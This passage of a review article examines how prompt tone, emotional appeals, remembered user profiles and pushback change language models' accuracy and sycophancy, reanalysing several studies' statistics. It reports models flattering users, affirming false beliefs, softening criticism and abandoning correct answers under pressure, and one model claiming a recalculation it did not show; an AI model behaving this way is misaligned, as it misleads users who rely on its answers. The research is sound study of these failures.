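where Q is the number of questions and R the number of runs. The term σ_q² stands for how much the effect of tone varies from question to question, and σ_r² for the random variation between runs. Going from one run to ten shrinks only the part that contains R. Only more questions can shrink the rest.

The run-based test does answer the narrower question of whether GPT-4o scored differently on those particular 50 questions, but the answer changed when Dobariya and Kumar (2026) reran them on GPT-4o in February 2026 for *Mind Your Tone*, a longer paper with the same main title. Very polite prompts scored 82.2% and very rude ones 82.6%, a gap of a fifth of a question. The same kind of test that had found very polite prompts significantly worse than neutral ones in 2025 now found them significantly better.

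### Larger tests

In *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout with the same polite and insulting openings, but used 1,446 questions from six subjects. They also asked each question ten times, but averaged the ten answers before comparing tones question by question, which avoids the mistake described above.

They compared very rude prompts with neutral and very polite ones for each subject and model, making 36 comparisons. The very rude prompts did worse in 27, better in five and the same in four. Nearly all the gaps were about two points or less, and only three were statistically significant: about three points in philosophy for both GPT-4o mini and Llama, and about two in law for Llama. With 36 tests at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about two significant results. The 27 worse results are also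 not independent evidence against rudeness, because each set of very rude answers was used in two comparisons. The results are consistent with rudeness slightly reducing accuracy for some models, and they don't support a four-point benefit from it.

The 2026 paper by Dobariya and Kumar also contains a larger test of 570 MMLU questions, ten from each subject, which adds two extreme tones. The sycophantic prompts called the model humanity's greatest invention, for example, and the threatening ones said it would be destroyed if it got the question wrong. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over ten runs.

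| Tone | GPT-4o | GPT-5-nano | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 80.8 | 78.1 | 89.8 | 60.5 |
| Very polite | 81.0 | 80.3 | 90.0 | 72.6 |
| Polite | 81.0 | 81.1 | 89.9 | 73.0 |
| Neutral | 81.3 | 82.4 | 89.4 | 70.9 |
| Rude | 81.0 | 79.8 | 90.3 | 72.5 |
| Very rude | 81.2 | 78.0 | 90.0 | 67.0 |
| Threatening | 79.3 | 71.2 | 90.7 | 64.2 |

GPT-4o, the model behind the famous result, had scores on very polite and very rude prompts that differed by about one question in 570. Ordinary politeness and rudeness made little difference to any of the four models, whose scores on "polite" and "rude" prompts differed by at most 1.3 points.

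Extreme messages had larger effects. Threats lowered GPT-5-nano's score by 11 points compared with neutral prompts, or about 63 questions, which is too many to be explained by the choice of questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gave the same answers in every run, so Dobariya and Kumar compared its results question by question. Flattery lowered its score by about ten points, threats by seven and insults by four, all statistically significant drops. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored best under threat, but it answered only seven or eight more questions correctly. That gain would be significant in a question-by-question comparison only if the threats had changed the outcome on no more than about a dozen questions in total.

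Dobariya and Kumar suggest that a threat can divert some models into safety checks and make others reason for longer. They call this speculative. A simpler possibility is that a model sometimes responds to the threat instead of giving an answer letter, which would presumably be marked wrong.

In *No Universal Courtesy*, Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026) collected 22,500 longer replies from five models in English, Hindi and Spanish. They used five kinds of wording, which ranged from friendly to condescending and included a bare command. Some prompts opened a conversation, while others followed a polite or a rude one. They report that polite prompts can raise quality by up to 11%, and that the best tone depends on the language and the model. In English, for example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best with friendly prompts and GPT-4o mini with bare commands.

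Their own statistical tests support less than this. The politeness of the prompt had a significant effect only in Spanish, where blunt, challenging prompts scored highest for all five models. In English, the only significant result was that replies scored 0.03 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, after a polite earlier conversation than after a rude one. No result was significant in Hindi.

The score averages eight automatic measures, such as grammar, readability and lack of toxicity, none of them a measure of factual accuracy. One is how closely the reply resembles the earlier questions in the conversation. If those questions contain insults, a civil reply will probably score lower on this measure, however good it is. Mehta and colleagues found that a rude conversation history mainly lowered this measure and the one for grammar, so part of the effect may come from the scoring.

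### When an insult is also an instruction

Besides tone, polite and rude prompts can differ in length, in whether they ask or command, and in what they imply about the answer. Angry people are often in a hurry, so a model may have learned that a short reply suits an angry message. Some rude prompts also contain useful advice. One of the "rude" openings in the 50-question study, "Try to focus and try to answer this question", is as much a request for care as an insult.

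This matters most for claims about cost. Companies usually charge for a model's output by the token, and each new token requires another pass through the model, so longer answers cost more. In *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Dobariya (2026) gave the same four models 570 MMLU questions in seven tones and told them to reason step by step before choosing a letter. They report that the number of output tokens varied by up to 44.3% across tones, while accuracy varied by at most three percentage points.

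The 44.3% is correct, but it comes from one model. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite wrote an average of 2,195 tokens after the polite prompt and 1,222 after the neutral one:

(2,195 − 1,222) / 2,195 = 44.3%.

The longer answer is 80% longer than the shorter one. The gap between the longest and shortest averages was about 23% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 13% for GPT-5-nano. At an illustrative price of $1 per million output tokens, the extra 973 tokens would cost about a tenth of a cent per question, or about $970 for a company that asked a million such questions.

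The 44.3% figure also does not compare polite prompts with rude ones. For that model, the rude prompt produced answers 35% longer than the neutral prompt did. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave its longest answers to threatening prompts, so Kumar's statement to Fortune that rude, threatening language produces shorter responses and polite language longer ones does not hold for every model.

A bigger problem is that the prompts contained different instructions. The neutral prompt included an instruction to "provide the single letter" of the correct option, the polite one to evaluate the question "carefully", and the rude one to leave out "any extra text". A model that follows instructions would produce answers of different lengths even if tone had no effect on it. The sycophantic and very polite prompts contained no instruction about care, speed or brevity, and their average answer lengths differed by less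 than 4% in every model. Both prompts are friendly, so this comparison cannot rule out an effect of rudeness, but it is consistent with the instructions causing most of the differences in length.

The evidence that tone can affect length is cleaner. Yin and colleagues also had models summarise news articles, always asking for two or three sentences. In English, the summaries got shorter as the prompts became less polite, although GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 wrote more again after the rudest prompt. The quality scores hardly changed.

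Hidden instructions can affect accuracy too. In the cost study, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 88.2% with the neutral prompt and 85.3% with the rude one. Kumar and Dobariya found 25 questions it got right after the neutral prompt and wrong after the rude one. The totals imply about eight had the opposite result. The coin-toss test gives p ≈ 0.005 for this split. But these were the highest- and lowest-scoring of seven tones, and allowing for all 21 pairs raises p to about 0.1.

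In about 20 of the 25 cases, the model picked a plausible wrong option, often after taking a shortcut. One question was about the angle at which to fire a cannon from a moving truck to send the ball as far as possible. After the rude prompt, which included a demand for an immediate answer, the model wrote 435 tokens and chose the textbook 45 degrees. After the neutral prompt, it wrote 10,358 tokens, worked out the ranges and correctly chose 49 degrees. The demand for speed could have caused this mistake even without the rudeness.

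Step-by-step reasoning may also protect a model from extreme tones. GPT-5-nano, which had lost 11 points under threat in the earlier test, scored 86.9% under threat in this one and 86.4% with the neutral prompt. Kumar and Dobariya also changed the wording of the threat, so the two tests are not strictly comparable. A better experiment would pair every tone with the same set of instructions, so that polite and rude users each asked for brevity half the time.

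### Emotional appeals, tips and threats

*Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) helped popularise the idea that an emotional plea improves a model's answers. The researchers added one of 11 sentences, such as "This is very important to my career", to prompts for six models. They reported a gain of 8% on 24 fairly simple tasks and 115% on 21 harder ones from the BIG-Bench collection.

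Both figures match the gains that Li and colleagues obtained by picking the best sentence for each task after seeing the scores. Averaged over all 11 sentences, accuracy on the simple tasks rose only from 51.65% to 51.98%, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 80.75% to 78.96%. (The average gain was larger, about two points, when the prompt included five worked examples.) With the best sentence for each task, the average across models was 55.24%. But even if none of the 11 sentences had any effect and their scores varied at random with a standard deviation of two points, the best would still score about 3.2 points above the average.

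The 115% also depends on a very low starting point. On the BIG-Bench scale, 0 is random guessing and 100 is a human expert. With prompts written by people, the best sentences raised the average score from 10.16 to 11.92, a relative gain of 17%. With prompts written by software, they raised it from 2.39 to 7.47, a relative gain of 213%. The 115% is the average of these two gains.

Later experiments have found much smaller effects. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, put a short emotional sentence before questions from six benchmarks. They tested six emotions, including anger, fear and happiness, on Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3.2, and most changes in accuracy were close to zero. On medical questions, "I am extremely angry" had little more effect than "I am angry", and sentences written by people had much the same effect as those written by GPT-4o.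 The effects were larger on questions about social situations, but the same emotion could help one model and hurt another.

Paraphrasing school arithmetic problems changed DeepSeek's accuracy far more than adding an emotional sentence did. It scored 94.97% with no emotional sentence, 94.77% after an angry one and 95.12% after a happy one. When Zhao and colleagues paraphrased the problems, its scores fell to between 88.4% and 93.5%.

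Zhao and colleagues also trained a small program to choose an emotional opening sentence for each question. It did better than the average result from using one emotion for every question, so the choice of opening sentence seems to matter for some questions. But the result does not establish that emotion was responsible, because the program had only emotional sentences to choose from. A program choosing among six unemotional sentences might have done as well.

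In *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity*, Patel and Liang (2026) compared prompts expressing joy, encouragement, anger and insecurity. They found that positive wording made the models' answers more accurate and less toxic but also more sycophantic, so wording that improves test scores could make advice less honest.

An offer of money can also contain an instruction. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) describes an experiment in which prompts offered GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 a tip of between $1 and $1,000 "for a perfect response". Either the money or the request for perfection could therefore improve the answer. Comparing a $1 tip with a $1,000 tip avoids this problem because only the amount changes.

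### Small averages can hide large swings

Wording can matter even when its average effect is near zero. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) compared "Please answer the following question" with "I order you to answer the following question". They asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each of 198 PhD-level science questions 100 times with each wording.

The two wordings gave similar results overall. In six comparisons, the only significant difference was that the share of questions GPT-4o mini answered correctly in most of its attempts was about six percentage points lower when the prompt gave an order. Differences on individual questions were much larger. GPT-4o's success rate changed by 61 points on one question and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another. Meincke and colleagues list the 20 largest differences, 17 of which would remain significant after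 a strict correction for testing 198 questions.

Such swings are most likely when a model is almost undecided between two options, because a small change in the prompt can then change its answer. They cancel out in the average if about as many answers change from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Courtesy may not be the cause, since a rewording with no social meaning might change just as many answers. The report lists these swings only for "please" against "I order".

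Users cannot easily exploit these swings, because they do not know in advance which wording suits which question. Someone who gets the right answer after rewriting a failed prompt more rudely may credit the rudeness, but a politer version might have worked too. Instructions about format had a more consistent effect. When Meincke and colleagues stopped telling the models how to format their answers, the share of questions that the models got right all 100 times fell by about 9 percentage points for GPT-4o and 12 for GPT-4o mini.

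### Which models researchers have tested

Most of these results come from small or older models. The newest models in the accuracy experiments are GPT-5-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash Lite, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3.2. Mehta and colleagues included Claude 3.7 Sonnet but did not measure its accuracy. None of these experiments included GPT-6, Gemini 4 or the Claude models released in 2026.

A stronger model may seem unaffected by tone only because the test is too easy. GPT-5-nano scored above 99% on the original 50 questions in every tone, and Dobariya and Kumar took this as a sign that tone doesn't affect more advanced models. On the harder set of 570 questions, the same model's scores varied by 11 points across tones. A useful test of current models would need many questions that they often get wrong. If tone changed the outcome on one question in ten, researchers would need about 2,000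 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point effect.

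## Warmth, sadness and familiarity: when models agree more

Exam questions contain no opinion to agree with, so they cannot be used to test whether social framing makes a model more agreeable. In everyday use, people tell chatbots what they think and how they feel, and many chatbots keep notes about them. These opinions, feelings and notes can each make a false or flattering answer more likely, but the size of the effect varies widely between models.

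### How researchers measure sycophancy

An answer that matches the user's view is not sycophantic if the view is right. To isolate the user's influence, researchers ask the same question twice and change only what the user reveals. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, used pairs like this one:

- "What is the capital of France?"
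- "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London."

A model that answers "Paris" to the first and "London" to the second has probably changed its answer to suit the user. Over many questions, the measure is

sycophancy = error rate with the false belief − error rate without it.

Suppose a model gets 100 of 500 questions wrong without the belief and 150 wrong with it. Its error rate rises from 20% to 30%, so its sycophancy score is 10 percentage points. Questions it gets wrong both times cancel out, so ignorance alone does not raise the score.

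Researchers can test the effect of a feeling or a relationship in the same way, by adding a sentence such as "I'm feeling down about everything lately" and measuring the change in errors. The result is harder to interpret because a sad sentence contains no answer for the model to agree with. Extra errors could come from the model trying to comfort the user or from the added sentence distracting it.

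Sycophancy is harder to measure in personal advice because there is no answer key. Some researchers compare the model's reply with the verdict of other people who read the same story, and others compare it with the model's reply when the story is about a stranger. Another option is to have people or models rate how sycophantic a reply seems. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), which developed such ratings over four studies, found that one component, excitement, was associated with favourable impressions of the AI, while another, obsequiousness, was not. Sycophancy also overlapped with perceived empathy, so these ratings may partly measure kindness, a problem that tests with a right answer avoid.

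### Training five models to be warm

Ibrahim and colleagues, at the Oxford Internet Institute, tested whether a friendlier style makes a model less accurate. They had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations to be more empathetic, informal and validating. They told it to keep the meaning and facts the same, and compared a random sample of 50 rewritten replies with the originals. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies: two sizes of Llama, Mistral-Small, Qwen 32B and GPT-4o. Human raters confirmed that the retrained models sounded warmer.

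The researchers tested the original and warm versions on 500 questions each from collections covering trivia, common misconceptions and medicine, and on 125 questions about disinformation. The models gave free-form answers, which GPT-4o marked. In an example from the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, the user asked whether Hitler escaped to Argentina in 1945. The original model replied that Hitler had killed himself in his Berlin bunker. The warm model called the question an "intriguing piece of history" and said many people believe he did escape.

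The original models got between 4% and 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. The average rise was 7.43 points. No task's average rose by as much as the 10 to 30 points reported in the paper's abstract and the press release, so that range must refer to particular combinations of model, task and message.

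The gap between warm and original models was widest when the user expressed sadness, at 11.9 points. Anger, happiness and closeness to the model did not significantly change the gap. When the user expressed admiration or deference towards the model, the gap narrowed to 5.24 points.

False beliefs also widened the gap. When the user stated one, the warm models made about 11 points more errors than the originals, and 12.1 points more if the user expressed an emotion as well. On questions with neither, the gap in the same analysis was 6.8 points. Warmth training therefore increased sycophancy, as defined above, by roughly

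11 − 6.8 ≈ 4 percentage points.

The warm models were already less accurate when the user had expressed no opinion, so more than half of the extra errors had nothing to do with agreeing with the user.

### Was warmth the cause?

Retraining can damage a model in ways unrelated to style. To check for this, Ibrahim and colleagues tested the warm and original models on two standard benchmarks, the MMLU exam questions and a set of school mathematics problems. The scores hardly changed, except that the smallest model, Llama 8B, lost 8.6 points on MMLU. Both versions also refused harmful requests at similar rates. The warm models wrote shorter replies, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, but adjusting for length only reduced the average rise in errors from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

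In the most useful control, the researchers trained Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than those of the original models to 13 points lower. The cold models made fewer errors than the warm models across all conditions, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of them.

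This rules out the idea that any retraining on these conversations would have done the same harm. It doesn't prove that warmth alone caused the harm, because the cold replies were also more direct, and directness may help when the right answer contradicts the user. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the two styles may differ in more than warmth. The distinction may not matter much to a developer, since a friendly style is usually somewhat less direct.

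The unchanged benchmark scores are also worrying because a developer that checked only general ability and refusals would have concluded that the warm models were fine. OpenAI has acknowledged that it had no specific deployment test for sycophancy when it released its April 2025 update of GPT-4o, which it later withdrew.

### A kind user is not the same as a warm model

In the Oxford study, researchers changed the models' own style through training. A user who writes "please" changes only one message, so the result doesn't show that being nice to a chatbot makes it less accurate.

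Ibrahim and colleagues also tried to make models warm without training them. They used a *system prompt*, the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation, to tell the original Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o to be warm. Accuracy again tended to fall, but by less than after training, and not consistently across models and tasks. The largest drops were 14 points for Qwen and 12 for Llama, both when the user had stated a false belief.

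Even this condition involves telling the model to be warm, which most polite users never do. Ordinary kindness would have the same effect only if it made the model's replies much warmer and that warmth then caused errors. The study offers little evidence that kindness makes replies much warmer. Expressions of closeness did not significantly widen the gap between warm and original models, and admiration narrowed it.

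Those figures also compare a warmth-trained model with its original version, so they do not measure how a user's feelings affect an ordinary model. The 11.9-point gap under sadness means that warmth training raised the error rate more when the user was sad, not that a sad message makes an unmodified chatbot wrong 11.9 points more often.

People who choose a "friendly" personality in a chatbot's settings or tell it to be supportive have the most reason to take notice, because this resembles the system-prompt condition. Someone who thanks a chatbot for adding up their expenses does not have the same reason to worry.

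### How a user's mood softens criticism

A user's stated mood can change what ordinary models say when the user needs criticism. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, without retraining them. They used 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Each model first commented on the actions of "the narrator", and later received the same post as if the user had written it.

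The models were much gentler with the user. Claude, which criticised the narrator in 94% of cases, dropped 27.7% of those criticisms when it replied to the user directly. Llama 3.3 70B dropped 46.3% of its own. The models rarely changed in the other direction.

Some of this difference may come from the instructions. The prompt about the narrator included a request for an evaluation, while the second version contained only the post. A model could reasonably offer less judgement when no one has asked for it.

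The test of mood avoids this problem, because the model was replying to the user in both versions. Li and colleagues added a system prompt saying that the user had recently felt one of seven moods, such as sadness, loneliness or happiness. Loneliness raised the share of criticisms that the models withheld by an average of 12.9 percentage points, and distress by 10.3. Joy had the smallest effect, at 7.8 points.

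Li and colleagues interpret a user's mood as a sign of vulnerability that makes models less critical. The result for joy suggests that this is only part of the explanation, since a happy user is not obviously vulnerable. Any personal detail might make a model treat the exchange as a friendly chat. The experiment compared descriptions of mood with no description, so it cannot separate the effect of mood from the effect of including any personal detail. A neutral description, such as that the user had recently moved house, would have helped to separate them.

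On posts from a second forum, which is for unpopular opinions, the models avoided the issue more often than they switched to agreement. When the system prompt described the user as angry, the share of GPT-4o's disagreements that turned into replies with no clear position rose by 63.2 points. This amounts to only about 24 replies, because GPT-4o had disagreed with just 9.6% of the 400 posts. Gemini 2.5 Flash also became much more evasive for nearly every user mood, while Claude hardly changed.

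Claude responded more strongly to a user's mood when the user stated it than when a hidden description supplied it. If the user mentioned their distress in an earlier message, Claude withheld 16 points more of its criticisms of the user's behaviour than when no mood was given. This is also the more natural situation, because people in distress often say so.

Withholding criticism is sometimes reasonable. A friend might comfort someone first and raise the problem later, and Li and colleagues measured only one reply. But many users ask for a verdict once and then act on it. A lonely person who asks whether they treated their sister badly may get a softer answer than a stranger would about the same events, and cannot tell from the answer that it was softened.

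### What a model remembers about the user

Familiarity can also build up without any expression of feeling. Chatbots often draw on earlier conversations, either by including them in the context or by condensing them into a short profile. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested both methods with real histories. For about two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot as they normally would. On average, each student made 90 queries and built up a history of about 34,000 tokens.

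The researchers then gave five models ten requests for advice, adapted from Reddit posts by people whom other readers had judged to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not hint that the user had done anything wrong. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic replies when the model had no history, and the change in percentage points when it had a student's conversations or a profile based on them.

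| Model | No history | With conversations | With profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36 | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73 | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61 | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41 | no significant change | no significant change |

With a profile, Gemini found no fault with the user in about three-quarters of cases, up from about a third without one. GPT 5.1 did not change significantly, but it already failed to criticise the user in 41% of cases without a profile.

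The length of the conversations may have mattered more than their content. Jain and colleagues also gave the models synthetic conversations of the same length that contained nothing about the student. These raised sycophancy by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama, which accounts for much or all of the rise with real conversations in those models. Llama also produced gibberish with 38% of the students' histories, and the researchers had to exclude those cases. Its results may partly reflect poor performance on long texts.

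Jain and colleagues presented each profile with an instruction to personalise the answer, so that wording may also have made models agree more. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested the content and the wording separately and found that both increased sycophancy. Giving a model extracted memories instead of the original chats multiplied sycophancy by 2.38 on science questions and 1.55 on moral ones. Using a memory-style prompt instead of a chat-style one multiplied it by 1.84 and 1.31, respectively. Although the proportional increases were larger on science questions, sycophancy was less common there, remaining below 4%. Summaries of the chats produced less sycophancy than extracted memories did, which suggests that a chatbot can remember its users without flattering them as much.

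Jain and colleagues also studied a subtler kind of sycophancy, in which the model describes an issue from the user's point of view without openly agreeing. They had Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini explain policies on topics such as immigration and taxes, and the students rated how closely each explanation matched their own politics on a four-point scale. On average, giving the models a student's history made no significant difference. The match improved only when the model could infer the student's politics from it. When the model could do so very accurately, the rating was about a quarter to half a point higher than when it could infer nothing. A model is therefore unlikely to slant a political explanation towards the user's views if their history is full of spreadsheet questions, but it might if they have often argued about politics.

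### Profiles in a larger test

In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta tested 14 models on 3,298 messages they had designed to invite agreement. They counted only *inappropriate agreement*, which means endorsing or failing to challenge a claim that calls for correction. Each message suited a particular fictional user, and the researchers varied the information the model had about that user.

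A one-paragraph profile of the user, placed directly before the message, raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points. Agreement rose in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). A profile of someone else had little effect. This supports the idea that models adapt to the person described, rather than merely becoming more agreeable whenever a prompt contains personal details.

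Long conversations had smaller effects. About 32,000 tokens of unrelated science and programming questions lowered inappropriate agreement by 1.45 points, whereas unrelated text in the student study raised sycophancy in three models, so length alone does not reliably cause sycophancy. Conversations that revealed something about a user raised agreement by 1.70 to 2.55 points, even when they came from a different user. When 32,000 tokens of unrelated questions separated the correct user's profile from the message, agreement was only 2.42 points higher than with no context.

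The average effect of a profile was much smaller here than the 45 points for Gemini in the student study, but the two tests counted different things. Jain and colleagues also limited each reply to 75 words, which leaves little room to both comfort and criticise someone. On the other hand, Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote each message for the user in the profile, so the profile was unusually relevant. Real profiles often contain details unrelated to the question.

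Inappropriate agreement varied more with how users phrased their claims than with the profile. Without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages in which the user seemed unreceptive to disagreement and 14.0% of those in which the user seemed open to it. The two groups contained different messages, so the claims themselves may explain some of the gap. Still, the gap gives users a reason to say they want to hear objections.

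Models can also use warmer language without changing their verdict. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) found that, on stories of personal conflict, seven of nine models used significantly more emotionally validating language when they had information about the user, but personalisation did not systematically change whom the models blamed. This conflicts with the large increases in the student study, and a more sympathetic reply does not by itself prove that the advice has got worse.

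### Improvements in newer models

Developers can reduce sycophancy by training against it. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million Claude.ai conversations from March and April 2026. An automatic classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, hold its position, praise ideas only as much as they deserved and speak frankly. Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of conversations in which people sought guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

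Emotion may explain part of the higher rate for relationships, but the rate may also be higher because Claude receives only one person's account of a quarrel and often cannot check it. The figures come from natural conversations on different subjects, so they cannot show which explanation is right.

Anthropic created artificial training conversations about relationships, based on the situations in which Claude was most likely to be sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was trained on these conversations, and its sycophancy rate on relationship guidance was half that of Opus 4.6. It also improved on other subjects, which suggests that it learned something more general than how to talk about relationships. Because Anthropic both trained the model and designed the measure, an outside test of the same two models would be stronger evidence.

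Pushing a model away from agreement can make it too negative. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, which describes the company's tests of the model, reports that sycophancy was "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6. But "wet blanket" replies, which are overly discouraging, dismissive or moralising, became slightly more common.

Many tests of sycophancy would miss that change. Bhattacharjee and colleagues label strong challenges to valid claims separately and do not count them towards their rate of inappropriate agreement, so a model that disagreed with everyone would score zero. Some of the Claude models they tested came close to zero, and the rate alone does not show whether those models judged well or disagreed out of habit.

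## Blame and pushback: when models give way, apologise or invent explanations

The office worker whose expenses came out £40 too low could have complained in several ways. "You left out the £40 taxi fare" is a *correction*, because it identifies the error. "This is useless" is *blame*, which only expresses displeasure. "That's wrong, are you sure?" is a *bare objection*, which claims there is an error but doesn't say where. A model can check a correction against the column of figures, but after blame or a bare objection, the only new information it has is that the user is unhappy.

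### How far an objection should move a model

People object to wrong answers more often than to right ones, so even an objection without reasons is evidence. Bayes' rule gives its weight. Suppose that 90% of a model's answers are right, and that users object to 60% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. The probability that an answer is wrong, given that the user objected to it, is

(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 0.06 / 0.15 = 40%.

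The objection has raised the chance of an error from 10% to 40%, so the model should check its work, but the answer is still more likely to be right than wrong. In 1,000 answers to yes-or-no questions, users would object to 60 wrong answers and 90 right ones. A model that always reversed itself would correct the 60 wrong answers but also change the 90 right ones, leaving 870 right answers instead of 900. With more than two possible answers it would do even worse, because it would sometimes replace one wrong answer with another. Always reversing would improve accuracy only if users objected to fewer than about 7% of the right answers.

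A model that rechecks can beat both the one that always reverses and the one that never does. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives a rule for when pushback helps. Let a be the share of answers that were right at first, c the share of wrong answers that the model corrects when challenged, and k the share of right answers that it abandons. Accuracy then changes by

(1 − a)c − ak,

which is positive when a is below c / (c + k). Qwen3-4B, one of the small open models that Lee tested, corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones when it had room for a full reply. If those rates held for the 150 objections in the example, the model would fix about 26 answers and spoil about 12, for a total of 914.

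### "Are you sure?"

In 2023, simply challenging a model's answer was often enough to change it. In the FlipFlop experiment, reported in *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) had ten models answer classification questions and then challenged every answer. The models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by an average of 17 percentage points. They changed 24% of answers when asked "Are you absolutely certain about that?" and 57% when told "I don't think so, are you sure?"

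Every model changed its wrong answers more often than its right ones. GPT-4 changed 30% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, but its accuracy fell by 6 points because it had started with many more right answers than wrong ones.

The experiment was harsher than ordinary use in one respect, because the simulated user challenged every answer. A challenge therefore gave no information about which answers were wrong. In the Bayes example, the 60% and the 10% would both become 100%, and the chance of an error would stay at 10% after a challenge. A model cannot detect that it has such a user, so even one that responded sensibly to ordinary objections could lose some accuracy in this test.

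Some later tests also report a single rate that combines changes from right to wrong answers with changes from wrong to right. According to *PARROT* (2025), the SycEval benchmark found "sycophancy" in about 58% of cases on mathematical and medical questions, but most of these were changes from wrong to right. Only changes from right to wrong count as capitulation.

### How newer models respond to pushback

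Newer models differ widely in how often they accept a user's mistaken objection. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) gave each model a student's correct solution to a problem in statics, the study of forces in structures at rest, along with a question in which the student insisted that the solution was wrong. On problems that the models could solve themselves, proprietary models rejected the correct solution 12.4% of the time. Gemini 4 Argon did so least often (1.6%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro most often (25.5%). Among three open-weight models, the rate was 34.6%. This is close to capitulation but not quite the same, because the models were judging the student's work and had given no earlier answer of their own.

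A model can resist one kind of pressure and give way to another. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed conversations with eleven proprietary models about 760,000 times, with and without a single line of pushback. In that line, the user either stated the opposite opinion or only questioned the answer. The table shows the resulting rise, in percentage points, in how often four of the models changed their verdict on a moral question.

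| Model | User states the opposite view | User mildly questions the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | +38.1 | +4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +25.5 | +4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +13.1 | +21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 | +15.2 |

Of the four models, GPT-5-mini looks the most sycophantic in the first column and nearly the least in the second. Insulting challenges changed the models' verdicts less than civil ones did.

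The moral questions had no answer key, but Huang and Zhang also gave six of the models arithmetic problems. Models that changed their answers at similar rates behaved very differently. Without pushback, Sonnet 4.6 wrote out calculations in 15% of its replies. In response to four of the six civil messages, it did so in 70% to 91% of replies, and most of those recalculations reached the correct verdict. Haiku 4.5 more often changed its answer without showing any work. In one conversation, it had worked through 54 rounds of a problem and reached the correct verdict. When the user disagreed, it announced a recalculation but showed none, and gave a new, wrong value. A user who saw only the announcement might think the model had checked its answer.

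Nine of the eleven models ran without visible reasoning, which probably made them give way more often than they would have with reasoning switched on. Lee found that Qwen3-4B handled challenges much better when it had more room to reason. When it could write only 96 tokens in response to a challenge, it corrected 12% of its wrong answers and its accuracy fell slightly. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43% and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. Even then, it abandoned 11% of the right answers to which it had originally given a probability of at least 90%.

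Very small models may have little ability to recheck their answers. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) challenged the trivia answers of two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The models abandoned 41.8% and 43.1% of their right answers and corrected only about 13% of their wrong ones. By Lee's rule, pushback would improve such a model's accuracy only if fewer than about a quarter of its answers were initially right. Larger models seem to do better. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) found that their sycophancy rates were up to 81.4% lower than those of smaller models in the same family.

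Models that withstand a single objection can still give way when the user persists. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026), researchers argued at length with leading models about claims the models had firmly rejected, and every model eventually accepted such a claim or suspended judgement. Social pressure can also weaken some models' refusals of harmful requests.

### Models that have become too stubborn

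Developers can reduce capitulation by making a model less willing to change its answer for any reason, but this is a poor solution if users often have good reasons. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested models with suggested answers that contradicted their own. Half the suggestions corrected a mistake and half introduced one. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. Opus looks much better on that measure alone, but it also resisted suggestions from sources described as trustworthy, such as a textbook or an expert. It adopted those only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet.

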